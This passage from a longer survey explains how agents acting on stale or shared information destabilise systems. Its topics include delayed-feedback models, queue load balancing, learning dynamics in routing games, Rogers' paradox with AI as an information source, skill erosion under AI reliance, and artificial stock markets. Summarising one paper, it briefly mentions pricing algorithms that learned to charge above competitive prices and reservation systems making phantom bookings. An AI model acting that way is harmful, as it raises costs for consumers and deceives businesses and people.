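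This improvement occurs because agents with different delays respond to different past moments, so they no longer all correct the same error at the same time. Fresher information cannot explain it, because no strategy has a delay below 5. A minority of agents with current information can also stabilize the system. The linear calculation above shows that the steady state is stable, whatever the other agents' delays, if at least a fraction ½(1 − 1/g) of agents have current information. This threshold is 35% in the example and never exceeds half, however high the gain.

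The equations describe an infinitely large population and predict lasting calm, but in a simulation with 5,000 agents, Youssefmir and Huberman found long calm periods broken by sudden bursts of volatility. When the share is steady, old and new data are the same, so every strategy performs equally well. Agents then have no reason to preserve the mixture of strategies that keeps the system stable, and the mixture drifts at random until the system becomes unstable. The share then swings sharply, some strategies start to outperform others, and agents switch to the better ones until the system settles again.

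In a simpler run with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5, faster switching between strategies made the bursts more frequent but shorter. Bursts also appeared when all agents had a delay of 10 and the strategies differed only in their bias towards one resource. Larger populations have smaller random fluctuations, but Youssefmir and Huberman argue that they are less stable than one would expect if errors simply averaged out, because the mix of strategies can still drift.

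They suggest that the same drift might explain why stock and currency markets alternate between calm and volatile periods. They did not test this on market data, and they acknowledge that bursts in exchange rates during high inflation may be amplified responses to outside events.

### Sending jobs to the shortest queue

Load balancing, the task of spreading jobs across servers, clearly shows the danger of acting on old data. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* studies jobs that arrive at random and each join one server's queue. A shared board lists the length of every queue, and the servers update it at fixed intervals. A job can join a random queue, the one with the shortest listed length among two or three random queues, or the one with the shortest listed length on the whole board.

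Joining the shortest queue of all is the best of these rules when the figures are current. In simulations of 100 servers at 90% of capacity, it did worse than random choice even when the figures were only slightly out of date. At that load, about 90 jobs arrive in the time it takes to process an average job. If ten servers appear idle and the board stays unchanged for that long, each of the ten receives around nine jobs while other queues empty. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and notes that the developers of TranSend, a real system, had seen queue lengths oscillate rapidly for the same reason.

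Comparing two random servers gave the shortest times over a wide range of update intervals, and it often beat comparing three by a substantial margin. When the figures were very old, picking one server at random was better. Simulations with eight servers showed the same pattern.

The rule of joining the shortest queue would pass a test against a fixed baseline. If all other jobs chose at random, every queue would receive new jobs at the same rate, so the shortest queue on the board would probably still be shorter than average, and a single job would gain by joining it. The rule fails when all jobs use it, as does the rule of always transmitting in the hospital ward.

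Results were similar when every job used figures of exactly the same age. When the age varied randomly from job to job around the same average, queues were much shorter under all the rules that used the board. Ages spread between zero and twice the average worked better than ages in a narrower range. Mitzenmacher attributes this to jobs that arrive together using different figures, some of them nearly current. This fits the result for the Hogg-Huberman model, in which varied delays and a minority of agents with current information both help.

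The herd also shrinks if each job adds itself to the listed queue as soon as it chooses, even though departures appear only at the next update. TranSend's developers solved their problem in essentially this way. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, this method did better than comparing two servers when there were many servers and long gaps between updates. However, it requires a central board that every job can change.

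### Learning too fast on two identical roads

Agents with up-to-date information can also overshoot if they react too strongly to each result. Suppose N drivers choose each day between two identical roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. If a fraction x takes the first road, the delays are Nx and N(1 − x). An even split is best, and it is also the only equilibrium when the population is large enough to treat as a continuous flow.

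The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a common method in computer science. Each driver keeps a weight for each road and chooses a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each day, the driver multiplies each road's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the road's cost. The step size ε is between 0 and 1, and a larger step makes the driver react more strongly to the day's traffic.

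If all drivers use the same probabilities, the odds of taking the first road, x/(1 − x), change each day by a factor of (1 − ε)^(N(2x − 1)). For a small step, this is close to e^(−εN(2x − 1)). Now suppose the first road has slightly more than half the traffic, so that x = ½ + δ. The logarithm of the odds is then about 4δ, and the day's traffic reduces it by 2εNδ. Dividing by 4 gives the next day's deviation:

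δ(next day) = (1 − εN/2) δ

The deviation shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the even split is stable only while εN is below 4. When εN is at most 2, traffic approaches the even split from one side. Between 2 and 4, it overshoots the split by less each day. Above 4, each overshoot is larger than the last until traffic settles into a two-day cycle.

In that cycle, the share on the first road alternates between x and 1 − x, so the logarithm of the odds must change sign every day. This requires

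2 ln(x/(1 − x)) = εN(2x − 1)

For a cycle between 90% and 10%, the left side is 4.39 and 2x − 1 is 0.8, so εN is about 5.5. With 1,000 drivers, a step of only 0.0055 is therefore enough to reverse the odds. On a day when 900 drivers choose the first road, the difference in cost is 800, which multiplies the odds of choosing that road by about 1/81, from 9:1 to 1:9.

Over two days, each road carries an average of 50% of the traffic, which is ideal. But on any one day, 90% of drivers face congestion of 0.9N and 10% face 0.1N, for an average of 0.82N. The cycle therefore makes average congestion 64% higher than the 0.5N everyone would face with an even split.

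| εN | Daily shares on the first road | Average cost compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | settles at 50% | equal |
| 4.06 | 60% and 40% | 4% higher |
| 4.39 | 75% and 25% | 25% higher |
| 5.49 | 90% and 10% | 64% higher |
| 9.38 | 99% and 1% | 96% higher |

A driver who stayed on one road would get 0.9N one day and 0.1N the next, an average of 0.5N. Each driver would therefore be better off not learning. As in the crowded minority game, the population is far from a Nash equilibrium, and drivers do worse because they react to results that their reactions will reverse.

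### Chaos in routing games

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that on two identical roads, once the even split is unstable, traffic converges to the same two-day cycle from every starting split except a countable set. As demand grows, nearly all drivers take one road one day and the other the next, and average travel time approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible. The price of anarchy remains 1 because the even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum.

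When the roads differ, let b be the share of drivers on the first road at equilibrium. In this model, with costs proportional to load, the price of anarchy is still 1, but the average cost divided by the optimal cost is

1 + Var(x) / (b(1 − b))

The long-run average of the share x always equals its equilibrium value b, so all of the loss comes from fluctuation and does not show up in average traffic. Each day, the logarithm of the odds changes by −a(x − b), where a measures how strongly drivers react and is about 2εN for the identical roads above. Since x never comes arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, the logarithm stays within fixed limits. Its daily changes must then average zero in the long run, so x must average b.

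The equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split and about 9.5 for a 70–30 split. Chotibut and colleagues proved that if the equilibrium split is uneven, high enough demand always leads to Li-Yorke chaos. In their simulations with a 70% equilibrium share, rising demand produced a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, then chaotic traffic. The theorem guarantees irregular paths from some starting points, but not necessarily from most, and regular cycles can reappear at higher demand. Chotibut and colleagues also extended the results to more than two roads, travel times that curve more steeply with traffic, and drivers who differ from one another.

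Even two drivers can produce such behaviour. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) scaled costs to lie between 0 and 1, gave both drivers the same starting probabilities and used a step size of 0.99995, almost the maximum. On identical roads, each driver's probability of taking the first road eventually alternated between about 86% and 14%. When one road was 40% more costly per driver and the step size was even larger, they found a three-day cycle, which implies Li-Yorke chaos.

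Palaiopanos and colleagues also proved that drivers always converge under a slightly different learning rule. This rule multiplies each weight by 1 − ε × cost, instead of by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost. The result holds for any number of drivers, even if they use different values of ε, as long as the multiplier stays positive. In a large population, that condition rules out strong reactions. If a road's cost can be as high as N, εN must be below 1, and at that level drivers using the original rule also converge when there are two identical roads.

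### When the price of anarchy is too optimistic

Chotibut and colleagues emphasise that for any fixed step, however small, enough demand makes the equilibrium unstable. But the demand required can be absurdly large. With a step of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, one of their own examples, the equilibrium on two identical roads would become unstable only with more than 5 × 10³⁰ drivers. In practice, instability depends on whether real learners react strongly enough to the differences in cost they face.

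Whether larger populations are less stable depends partly on how drivers measure cost. When cost equals load, doubling the number of drivers doubles the differences in cost to which each driver reacts. If drivers measured cost as a fraction of the worst possible traffic jam, the number of drivers would not affect stability, and the even split would be stable for any step up to 0.98. Theorists often scale costs this way, but Chotibut and colleagues object that it hides the size of the loss, because a small fraction of the worst jam possible in a large city can still be many hours. Their objection concerns how to measure the loss and does not settle whether real drivers react to hours or to fractions.

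Shrinking the step over time eventually restores the usual guarantees. A learner's regret is the difference between its travel time and that of the best single road in hindsight. If average regret falls to zero, price-of-anarchy bounds apply even when traffic never settles. But with multiplicative weights, the standard guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the longest possible travel time. Chotibut and colleagues estimate that New York's drivers might need hundreds of years to reach it. They also show that if the step shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, demand that grows in proportion to √n can keep traffic chaotic forever. This result assumes that demand grows without limit and the roads never improve.

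In simulations by Appavoo and colleagues, cited as practical evidence, 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related method failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choice. The researchers mainly blamed slow learning, so these simulations support the warning about long waits better than they support the theory of overshooting.

### What the number of agents changes

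Adding agents does not always make overshooting worse. The Hogg-Huberman equation contains only shares, so a larger population has the same stable range of delays and less random noise. On the two roads, more drivers make overshooting worse because each driver then reacts to a larger difference in travel time, which raises the gain. In load balancing, overshooting depends on how many jobs arrive at each apparently idle server before the next update.

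Palaiopanos and colleagues note that drivers always reach an equilibrium if they switch to better roads one at a time, since each driver then sees the effect of the previous switch. Spreading decisions out is not enough if the information is old. In the Hogg-Huberman model, agents decide at separate random moments and still overshoot, because many of them decide before any can see the result.

### AI systems trained as if the world did not react

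The drivers on the two roads treat each day's costs as facts about the roads, although their own choices produced them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers make a similar mistake. A typical system learns from fixed data and then from a fixed model of what people reward, and its developers measure progress on fixed tests. The data, model and tests stay the same whatever the system does, but people, institutions and other AI systems change in response to it. When employers adopt automated screening, for example, job candidates may rewrite their applications to suit it.

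Deploying a policy (a rule for choosing actions) changes how the environment behaves or what it rewards, because other agents respond. Trivedi and colleagues call this endogenous non-stationarity. They call the resulting difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance after deployment the "train-test-deploy gap."

A navigation app for the two roads shows how large the gap can be. Suppose its developers train it on data from a day when 90% of drivers took the first road. The best policy on that data is to take the second road, where congestion was 0.1N. A single driver who follows the app the next day, while everyone else repeats their choice, faces congestion of about 0.1N, but if all drivers follow it, they all face congestion of N.

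Trivedi and colleagues mainly argue that this kind of optimisation undermines itself, because the more aggressively a system exploits a historical pattern, the faster other agents adapt and make the pattern obsolete. They expect the effect to be larger for more capable systems, which give others stronger reasons to adapt.

Even if this is right, the loss of a pattern doesn't necessarily hurt the group. The app sends its users to an underused road. If the same share of drivers on each road use the app and the other drivers keep their habits, traffic splits evenly when 44% of all drivers use it, and the average cost falls from 0.82N to 0.5N. The cost rises above its original level only when more than 89% use it.

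The main text of the paper argues from definitions and examples. These include real cases, such as pricing algorithms that learned to charge more than the competitive price, and imagined ones, such as reservation systems that make phantom bookings until restaurants listed as full have empty tables. Trivedi and colleagues do not report an experiment that varies a system's capability and measures how quickly others adapt or how much the group loses. Ignoring other agents' reactions also does not always cause failure. The drivers on two identical roads ignore those reactions completely and still reach the best possible split when εN is below 4.

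Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a capable system could learn to predict how others will adapt, because deployment creates situations that past data do not cover, other agents may react to the prediction itself, and the possible combinations of responses are too numerous to model. These obstacles are serious in an open society but smaller in a simple setting such as the minority game, where agents that fully accounted for their own effect on the result reached a Nash equilibrium with smaller swings. Trivedi and colleagues add that even accurate prediction would not make it legitimate for a system to impose outcomes on people who cannot contest them.

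They also consider the objection that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. They reply that recommendation algorithms have already increased political polarisation, and that by the time the evidence of wider harm is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to correct. This is an argument for precaution and does not establish how large the effect is.

Their main proposal is to test an AI system among other agents that adapt to it as real agents would, so that the score describes the whole group's behaviour. They think no existing test meets all their requirements. Since the system and the other agents may try to model each other, the test's designers would have to decide how many layers of mutual prediction to include.

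## Copying others instead of finding out

An agent that needs to know what works can find out for itself, which takes effort, or copy someone who may already know. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copying that takes little effort can leave a population no better off than if nobody could copy. Rogers tested the common belief that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must on average help the species that has it. The test was a thought experiment about an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn by trying things out, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

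### Rogers' paradox

Snerdwumps have two possible behaviours, and the environment determines which one is right. In each generation a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which both behaviours are equally likely to be right. A random guess earns 0 on average, and the right behaviour earns 1. A learner always finds the right behaviour but loses c by learning, so it earns 1 − c whatever the others do.

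A copier's behaviour comes down a chain of earlier copiers from somebody who learned it. If a share p of the population copies, that learning took place τ generations ago with probability p^(τ−1)(1 − p). The behaviour is still right if no disturbance has occurred since, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. Otherwise it is no better than a guess. Adding up all the values of τ gives the copier's average payoff:

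(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)]

When copiers are very rare, a copier's payoff is close to 1 − u, so copying has a higher payoff than learning if u is smaller than c. When everybody copies, the payoff is zero because nobody is observing the environment. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads until both have a payoff of 1 − c, which happens when the share of learners is u(1 − c) / [c(1 − u)]. The average payoff is then the same as if everyone learned for themselves, a result researchers call Rogers' paradox.

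The table applies these formulas to a learning cost of 0.3 and a 5% chance of disturbance.

| Share who copy | Average age of copied information, in generations | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 62% | 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 88% (equilibrium) | 8.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

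The population does best when about 62% of its members copy. But at that point a learner can still gain by switching to copying, so learners keep switching until the population does no better than it would with no copying. As on Pigou's narrow road, each switch harms others, because it leaves later copiers with older information.

The environment changes in 5% of generations whatever the snerdwumps do, but the reliability of copied information depends on how many of them copy. A copied behaviour is up to date 95% of the time when copying is rare, but only 70% of the time at equilibrium.

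Rogers pointed out that the result doesn't depend on the exact formula. It holds whenever the payoff from copying falls steadily as copying spreads, starting above the payoff from learning and ending below it. If copying is perfect, the result also depends on the environment changing. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates the paradox, about 80% of agents copied when the environment changed in one generation in ten. The population's payoff fluctuated because each change made all copied behaviour wrong at once, and on average it was no higher than that of learners. When the environment never changed, nearly everyone copied and the population did better than learners alone.

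### Letting others experiment first

*Model 18* compares copiers to "scrounger" birds, which follow other birds to food instead of searching for it. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* studies agents that can either explore a changing set of options or copy what others have found. If copying is more likely to succeed than exploring, it has a high payoff when few agents copy, but the payoff falls towards zero as more do.

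Agents can be tempted to wait for others to test something even when their environment doesn't change. Suppose any of ten agents can test a new service, which lowers the tester's payoff by 0.3, and a single test gives all ten a benefit of 1. If exactly one agent tests, the average payoff is 0.97. But if the agents decide independently and all test with the same probability, they are in equilibrium only when waiting and testing have the same expected payoff, 0.7. Each agent then tests with a probability of about 12.5%, and 26% of the time nobody does. The average payoff is 0.7, the same as if every agent had run its own test. AI agents face the same temptation if they can wait for a shared report instead of testing a service themselves.

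### Asking an AI system that learns from everyone

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system that learns from the whole population. They simulated 1,000 agents for 200,000 steps. Each step works as follows.

1. With probability 0.01 the environment changes, and everyone's behaviour becomes outdated.
2. Each agent learns alone, copies a random agent or asks the AI. Learning alone succeeds with probability 0.627, which is a 0.66 chance of success reduced by a 5% cost. Copying and asking are free, but they work only if the source is right.
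3. Agents with the right behaviour survive with probability 0.93 and the rest with probability 0.85. New agents replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.
4. The AI updates to match the population, so its chance of being right equals the share of agents who are right.

The population's long-run score was 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93) with or without the AI. Making the AI easier to use or more reliable relative to copying people did not change this. An AI that only reflects the population's average knowledge is about as likely to be right as a randomly chosen person, so asking it creates the same incentives as copying.

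*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) derives a formula for an AI model's accuracy when people's writing becomes its training data. Some people find facts out at cost c, while others ask the model and write down its answer. If everyone has the same cost, the model's accuracy settles at 1 − c, regardless of its design. At a cost of 0.3, the model is right 70% of the time. If people copy perfectly and the model writes none of the text directly, the share of people who must find facts out to sustain that accuracy is the same as in Rogers' formula, about 12% when 5% of facts change between models. If the model writes 30% of the text itself, the share rises to about 18%.

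The strict paradox requires everyone to have the same learning cost. When Le spread learning costs evenly between 0 and 0.6 and the model wrote 30% of the text, the average payoff was 0.84, up from 0.70 without the model. The gains went to people who had the highest learning costs. Copying errors have the opposite effect, because if text copied from the model loses facts, somebody must keep learning even in a world that never changes.

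Le derived these results mathematically and checked them by simulation, but did not test them with real users. In a separate experiment, Le showed that copied knowledge can become outdated in a language model. Le repeatedly trained a small model (125 million parameters) on sentences about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In each generation, 30% of the text was current and the rest came from the previous model. When the model also kept what it had learned before, its accuracy was 65% if nobody moved, but 28% if 40% of the people moved each generation. In the second case, 21% of its answers named a city where the person used to live.

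### Choosing whom to copy, and checking the answer

Agents can choose whom to copy, but some ways of choosing do not help. *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies* (2023) reports that the paradox persisted when copiers preferred the fittest individuals and when they copied only learners. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* finds that copying similar people can make shared knowledge more accurate, but only up to a limit set by how well similarity predicts who is right.

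Collins and colleagues tested two kinds of check. In the first, agents could ask the AI only when they expected that to work better than learning on their own. They relied on the AI much less, but the population's score did not improve. The rule helps each agent avoid a bad source, but at equilibrium asking the AI was already no worse than learning on their own, so the rule had no loss to prevent.

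In the second, agents asked the AI, found out whether its answer worked, and learned on their own if it didn't. This raised the population's score. For example, if the AI is right 58% of the time, an agent using this rule is right 84% of the time, because learning on its own succeeds in 62.7% of the cases where the AI fails. Successful corrections also improve the knowledge the AI learns next. The benefit was smaller when the environment changed very quickly.

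Collins and colleagues made the check itself free and perfectly reliable. Le calculated how much it can cost. Suppose finding out costs c, checking an answer costs v, and the model is right with probability a. Someone who checks earns 1 − v − (1 − a)c, because they pay to find out only when the answer is wrong. At the original equilibrium, where a = 1 − c, this beats learning alone if

v < c(1 − c)

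Selective copying escapes the paradox when people can recognise a wrong answer at low cost and can still find the right one. With a learning cost of 0.3, checking must cost less than 0.21. If it costs 0.05, the average payoff settles at a stable equilibrium of 0.93 instead of 0.70. When learning costs 0.8, the limit on the cost of checking is even lower, at 0.16, or a fifth of the learning cost.

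The AI could also bring in new information itself, for instance by running code or taking measurements. When Collins and colleagues let the AI learn directly from the environment, the population's knowledge improved substantially if that learning was reliable and took few resources, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. If the AI learned often but badly, knowledge declined unless people checked its answers.

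### When AI use leaves people worse off

In Rogers' model, the population's average payoff cannot settle below that of learners, because copiers' mistakes do not hurt learners. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) considers people who work in pairs and share the benefits, so one person's poor work also harms their partner. Each person can do their share, delegate it to AI, which takes less effort, or do nothing. AI work is as good as human work when few people use AI, but it gets worse as more people use it and later models train on AI output.

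In one example, a person's own work is worth 4.5 and takes 2 in effort, while using AI takes 1.5. Half the value of any work goes to the partner. People keep switching to AI until its work is worth 3.5. At that point, using AI saves a person 0.5 in effort and loses them 0.5, their half of the drop in value, so no one else gains by switching. The partner also loses 0.5 but saves nothing. Half the population ends up using AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

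Baumann and colleagues proved that AI always lowers the average payoff in this model if people would do the task without AI and the equilibrium mixes human and AI work. For tasks that people would otherwise leave undone, AI raises the average payoff whenever people use it. The proof assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is already false for many tasks, and that more use always makes AI worse. Progress from other sources could outweigh the decline caused by use.

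### Skill erosion and lock-in

Checking an answer helps little if people can no longer find out for themselves. Collins and colleagues also simulated agents who checked the AI's answers but whose chance of learning alone shrank by a tenth each time they used it. After seven uses, that chance had fallen by more than half, and the population knew less than when using the AI didn't reduce it. When agents could also copy people, they gradually abandoned the AI and their knowledge stayed high, even though copying people carried a larger penalty than using the AI.

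In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) asks when a population that relies on AI can return to working without it. Agents who work alone earn a payoff equal to their skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 during AI use. AI users earn a fixed benefit, b. Agents occasionally compare payoffs with a random peer and tend to copy the choice of whoever earns more. AI users who copy an expert by giving up AI do not anticipate that their payoff will equal their own eroded skill.

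AI spreads through a population of experts only if b is above 1. In a population of AI users, someone who stops using AI starts with almost no skill and may give up before regaining it. Lambiotte shows that independent work spreads only if the average skill of people who quit AI, over the time they hold out, exceeds b. If skills adjust a fifth as fast as agents reconsider how they work, that happens only if b is below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population keeps whichever way of working everyone already uses. At b = 0.6, for example, AI users earn 40% less than a population of experts would, but anyone who quits earns even less at first. Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1.

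A temporary advantage can trap a population in reliance on AI. Lambiotte started with agents who mostly worked alone at a benefit of b = 0.6, let them occasionally choose at random, raised b to 1.2 for a while and then restored it. None of the 20 simulated populations remained reliant on AI after 15 time units at the higher benefit, but all of them did after 17. If agents reconsider about once a week, four months of low prices would be enough.

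Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes escape possible at higher values of b. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this threshold, but when forgetting is faster, fewer AI users can tip a population into dependence. In simulations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill, populations returned to independent work when the non-users were skilled, but became fully reliant on AI when most of the skill belonged to its users.

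*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) also models an effect that counteracts lock-in. AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work, so lock-in occurs only if skill erosion outweighs this crowding. In the paper's main example, where expert work earns 1, a simple theory based on average skill gives two stable states for AI benefits between 0.33 and 0.92. When agents have individual skills that adjust about as fast as they switch, the range narrows to 0.79 to 0.96, because people who still work without AI stay skilled and others have a reason to imitate them. But this persistence of skill can also divide a population into experts and people who can do little without AI. Making AI output more varied weakens crowding and so makes widespread use harder to reverse.

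Neither skill-erosion model bases its thresholds on real adoption data, and both assume that agents imitate others without looking ahead. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which people who had AI help with mathematics and reading could perform worse later without it, but they note that these short-term effects do not establish lasting skill loss. In their model, lock-in disappears if AI users keep enough of their skill, as they might when an AI system helps them practise instead of supplying finished answers.

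## Forecasting in simulated markets

A share price can change simply because traders revise their forecasts of it. Someone who expects the price to rise buys now, which pushes up today's price. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) expresses this as a formula. Today's price is the average forecast of the next price and dividend combined, weighted towards confident traders, divided by 1 + r, where r is the interest rate traders can earn elsewhere. At 10% interest, raising the average forecast from 110 to 121 raises today's price from 100 to 110.

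Traders therefore need to forecast each other's forecasts. If they are identical and know it, they can calculate the price from the dividends they all expect. If they differ, Arthur and colleagues argue, they can't work out what the others expect, even with unlimited reasoning power, so they have to try out forecasting rules and keep those that work, as at El Farol. But unlike a shared forecast of a quiet evening at the bar, which leads everyone to go, a shared forecast of a higher share price tends to come true, at least for a while, because traders who expect the rise buy shares.

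### How the Santa Fe market works

Arthur and several colleagues began building the Santa Fe artificial stock market in 1989 to study such traders. *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria* (Joshi, Parker and Bedau, 2002) uses a version with 25 traders, 25 shares of one stock and 10% interest on cash. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules.

1. The stock's dividend changes at random, usually staying close to its last value. The computer then describes the market by answering 14 yes-or-no questions. Six "technical" questions concern past prices, such as whether the price is above its 20-period average. Six "fundamental" questions compare the price with the value that dividends justify. The last two always have the same answer, so they show whether traders act on useless information.
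2. Every rule has a condition, which requires a yes or a no to some questions and ignores the rest. Each trader finds the rules whose conditions fit the market and picks one at random, with better odds for rules that have been accurate.
3. The chosen rule forecasts the next price plus dividend as F = a(p + d) + b, where p and d are the current price and dividend. One possible rule forecasts 96% of the current total if the price is above its 20-period average but has not risen over the last 50 periods.
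4. The trader wants to hold (F − (1 + r)p) / (λv) shares, where λ measures dislike of risk and v is the average squared error of the rule's past forecasts.
5. A "specialist", an extra agent that runs the market, finds the price at which traders together want exactly the 25 available shares.
6. Traders see the result and update the accuracy of their rules.

Every K periods, a genetic algorithm revises each trader's rules. It discards the worst 12% and replaces them with new rules, made by combining two successful rules or by randomly altering one.

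Steps 4 and 5 show how forecasts affect the price. If all traders have the same v, the price is (average F − λv) / (1 + r). With λ = 0.5, v = 4 and an average forecast of 112, the price is 100. It rises by 0.4 if one trader raises a forecast by 11, and by 10 if all 25 do. Forecasting errors also affect the price directly. If v triples to 12, the price falls to about 96, because traders demand a discount for the extra risk.

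Arthur and colleagues found that when traders revised their rules slowly, the market settled near a rational-expectations equilibrium, in which forecasts are right on average given the prices they produce. When traders revised their rules faster, they relied more on technical rules, trading volume rose, and bubbles and crashes appeared.

### Choosing how often to revise

Joshi and colleagues asked which speed traders would choose for themselves. They treated the interval K as each trader's move in a game and final wealth as the payoff. To estimate the payoffs, they gave all but one of the traders the same interval (5, 10, 50, 100, 250 or 5,000 periods) and tried about a dozen intervals for the remaining trader. They ran the market about six times for each combination.

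When the others revised more often than every 100 periods, the lone trader did best by revising less often than they did. When the others revised less often than that, it did best by revising more often. Its best interval matched theirs only at 100, so this was the only Nash equilibrium with a common interval among the speeds tested. Joshi and colleagues suggest that frequent revisers miss long-lasting patterns in prices and infrequent revisers miss brief ones. A lone trader can profit from the patterns the others miss without trading enough to erase them.

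The researchers then gave all traders the same interval and compared twelve values from 10 to 10,000, with 30 runs of 300,000 periods for each. Prices varied most, and traders ended up poorest, at intervals between 10 and 100. At intervals between 1,000 and 10,000, prices were significantly steadier and traders significantly richer. All traders would therefore gain if they all revised less often. But a trader who does so alone gives up the profit from brief patterns and hardly steadies prices, since the others keep revising every 100 periods. If everyone agreed to revise every 1,000 periods, any one trader could gain by breaking the agreement.

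A second experiment shows the two parts of this argument more clearly. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, Joshi, Parker and Bedau fixed the interval at 100 and let traders use either fundamental rules alone or both fundamental and technical rules. The table gives one trader's average final wealth over 45 runs, in tens of thousands, with error margins of 5 to 7.

| | The 25 others use technical rules | The 25 others exclude them |
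|---|---|---|
| The trader uses technical rules | 113 | 154 |
| The trader excludes them | 97 | 137 |

Using technical rules adds 16 or 17 to a trader's wealth whatever the others do, yet everyone has 113 when all use them and 137 when nobody does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has the same best choice regardless of what the others choose, but all would be better off if everyone chose differently. Adopting technical rules costs the other traders more in total than the adopter gains. A trader loses about 40 when the 25 others adopt them. If that loss builds up evenly, each adopter gains about 16 but reduces the wealth of each of the 25 other traders by 1.6, or 40 in total.

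Joshi and colleagues attribute the loss to self-fulfilling forecasts. When many traders expect prices to rise, they buy, which pushes prices up and makes trend-following rules look accurate until the bubble bursts. When technical rules were widely used, the variability of prices roughly doubled, and the correlation between prices and the value justified by dividends fell to about a third of its former level. The added noise made everyone's forecasts less accurate.

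Traders could not change their strategy during a run in either experiment, so the results show which strategy the incentives favor but not whether traders would come to adopt it. Joshi and colleagues also did not establish why the equilibrium is at 100 or how it depends on the model's settings.

### A fault in the genetic algorithm

Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, found that the market's program itself pushed traders towards technical rules. When the genetic algorithm altered part of a rule's condition, it had a two-thirds chance of dropping a question the rule used and the same chance of adding one it ignored. If a share P of questions is in use, the share after alteration is

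P/3 + 2(1 − P)/3 = (2 − P)/3

Repeated changes move this share towards one half, even if the questions are useless. Successful rules usually used a much smaller share, so the changes mostly added questions. Traders who revised their rules more often also went through these changes more often, so they appeared to prefer complicated technical rules.

Ehrentreich replaced this step with one that kept the average number of questions constant. Traders eventually stopped using technical and fundamental questions, whatever their revision interval. They could still find patterns, since they used the questions and forecast better when Ehrentreich made dividends rise and fall in a regular cycle.

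The prisoner's dilemma largely disappeared too. Fast learners and traders with technical rules still gained an advantage while the price was moving toward equilibrium, but afterwards the wealth of all groups grew at nearly the same rate. Ehrentreich suggests that the earlier results were probably also temporary effects of this warm-up phase. That explanation fits the original version poorly, because in a typical run of that version, a lone technical trader's lead kept growing for all 300,000 periods. The faulty alteration step is a more likely cause.

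Fast revision still made prices less stable in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model* (Ehrentreich, 2004). At the rational-expectations equilibrium, the standard deviation of price movements that a simple forecast could not explain should be 2. It was 2.08 when traders revised every 1,000 periods, 2.14 when they revised every 250, 2.23 at every 20 and 3.40 at every period. If it rises steadily between these points, it would be less than 7% higher with revision every 100 periods than with revision every 1,000. Ehrentreich concludes that the market's creators were almost right, but for the wrong reason.

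LeBaron, one of those creators, accepted in a 2009 review of Ehrentreich's book that the original result depended on the alteration step. But LeBaron added that traders in the corrected market may have abandoned technical rules mainly through random drift, because noisy prices make it hard to tell which rules are better. Technical rules even seemed to make smaller forecasting errors than other rules. The correction therefore removes the evidence that technical trading must take over, but does not show that technical trading is useless.

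LeBaron also doubts that final wealth is a good measure of success in this market. Traders choose shares by weighing expected gain against risk over one period, without considering long-run wealth. Also, one trader's purchase is another's sale, so a bad forecast moves money between traders without reducing the total. All four cases in the payoff table used the same dividends, so lower average wealth must come from share prices or from the model's charge for the use of capital. Joshi and colleagues do not separate the two.

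### Paying for an accurate forecast

Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, study a market simple enough to analyse with equations. Producers, such as farmers, must decide how much to supply before they know the price. Each can pay C for an accurate forecast, which takes the other producers' behaviour into account, or use a free "naive" forecast that the next price will equal the last one. They choose between the two according to past profit. The share who buy the accurate forecast is

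n = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βN))

where A and N are the latest profits from the accurate and naive forecasts, and A is net of the cost C. The number β, called the intensity of choice, measures how strongly producers respond to profit. If β is 0, they split evenly, and if it is very large, nearly all of them choose whichever forecast has just earned more.

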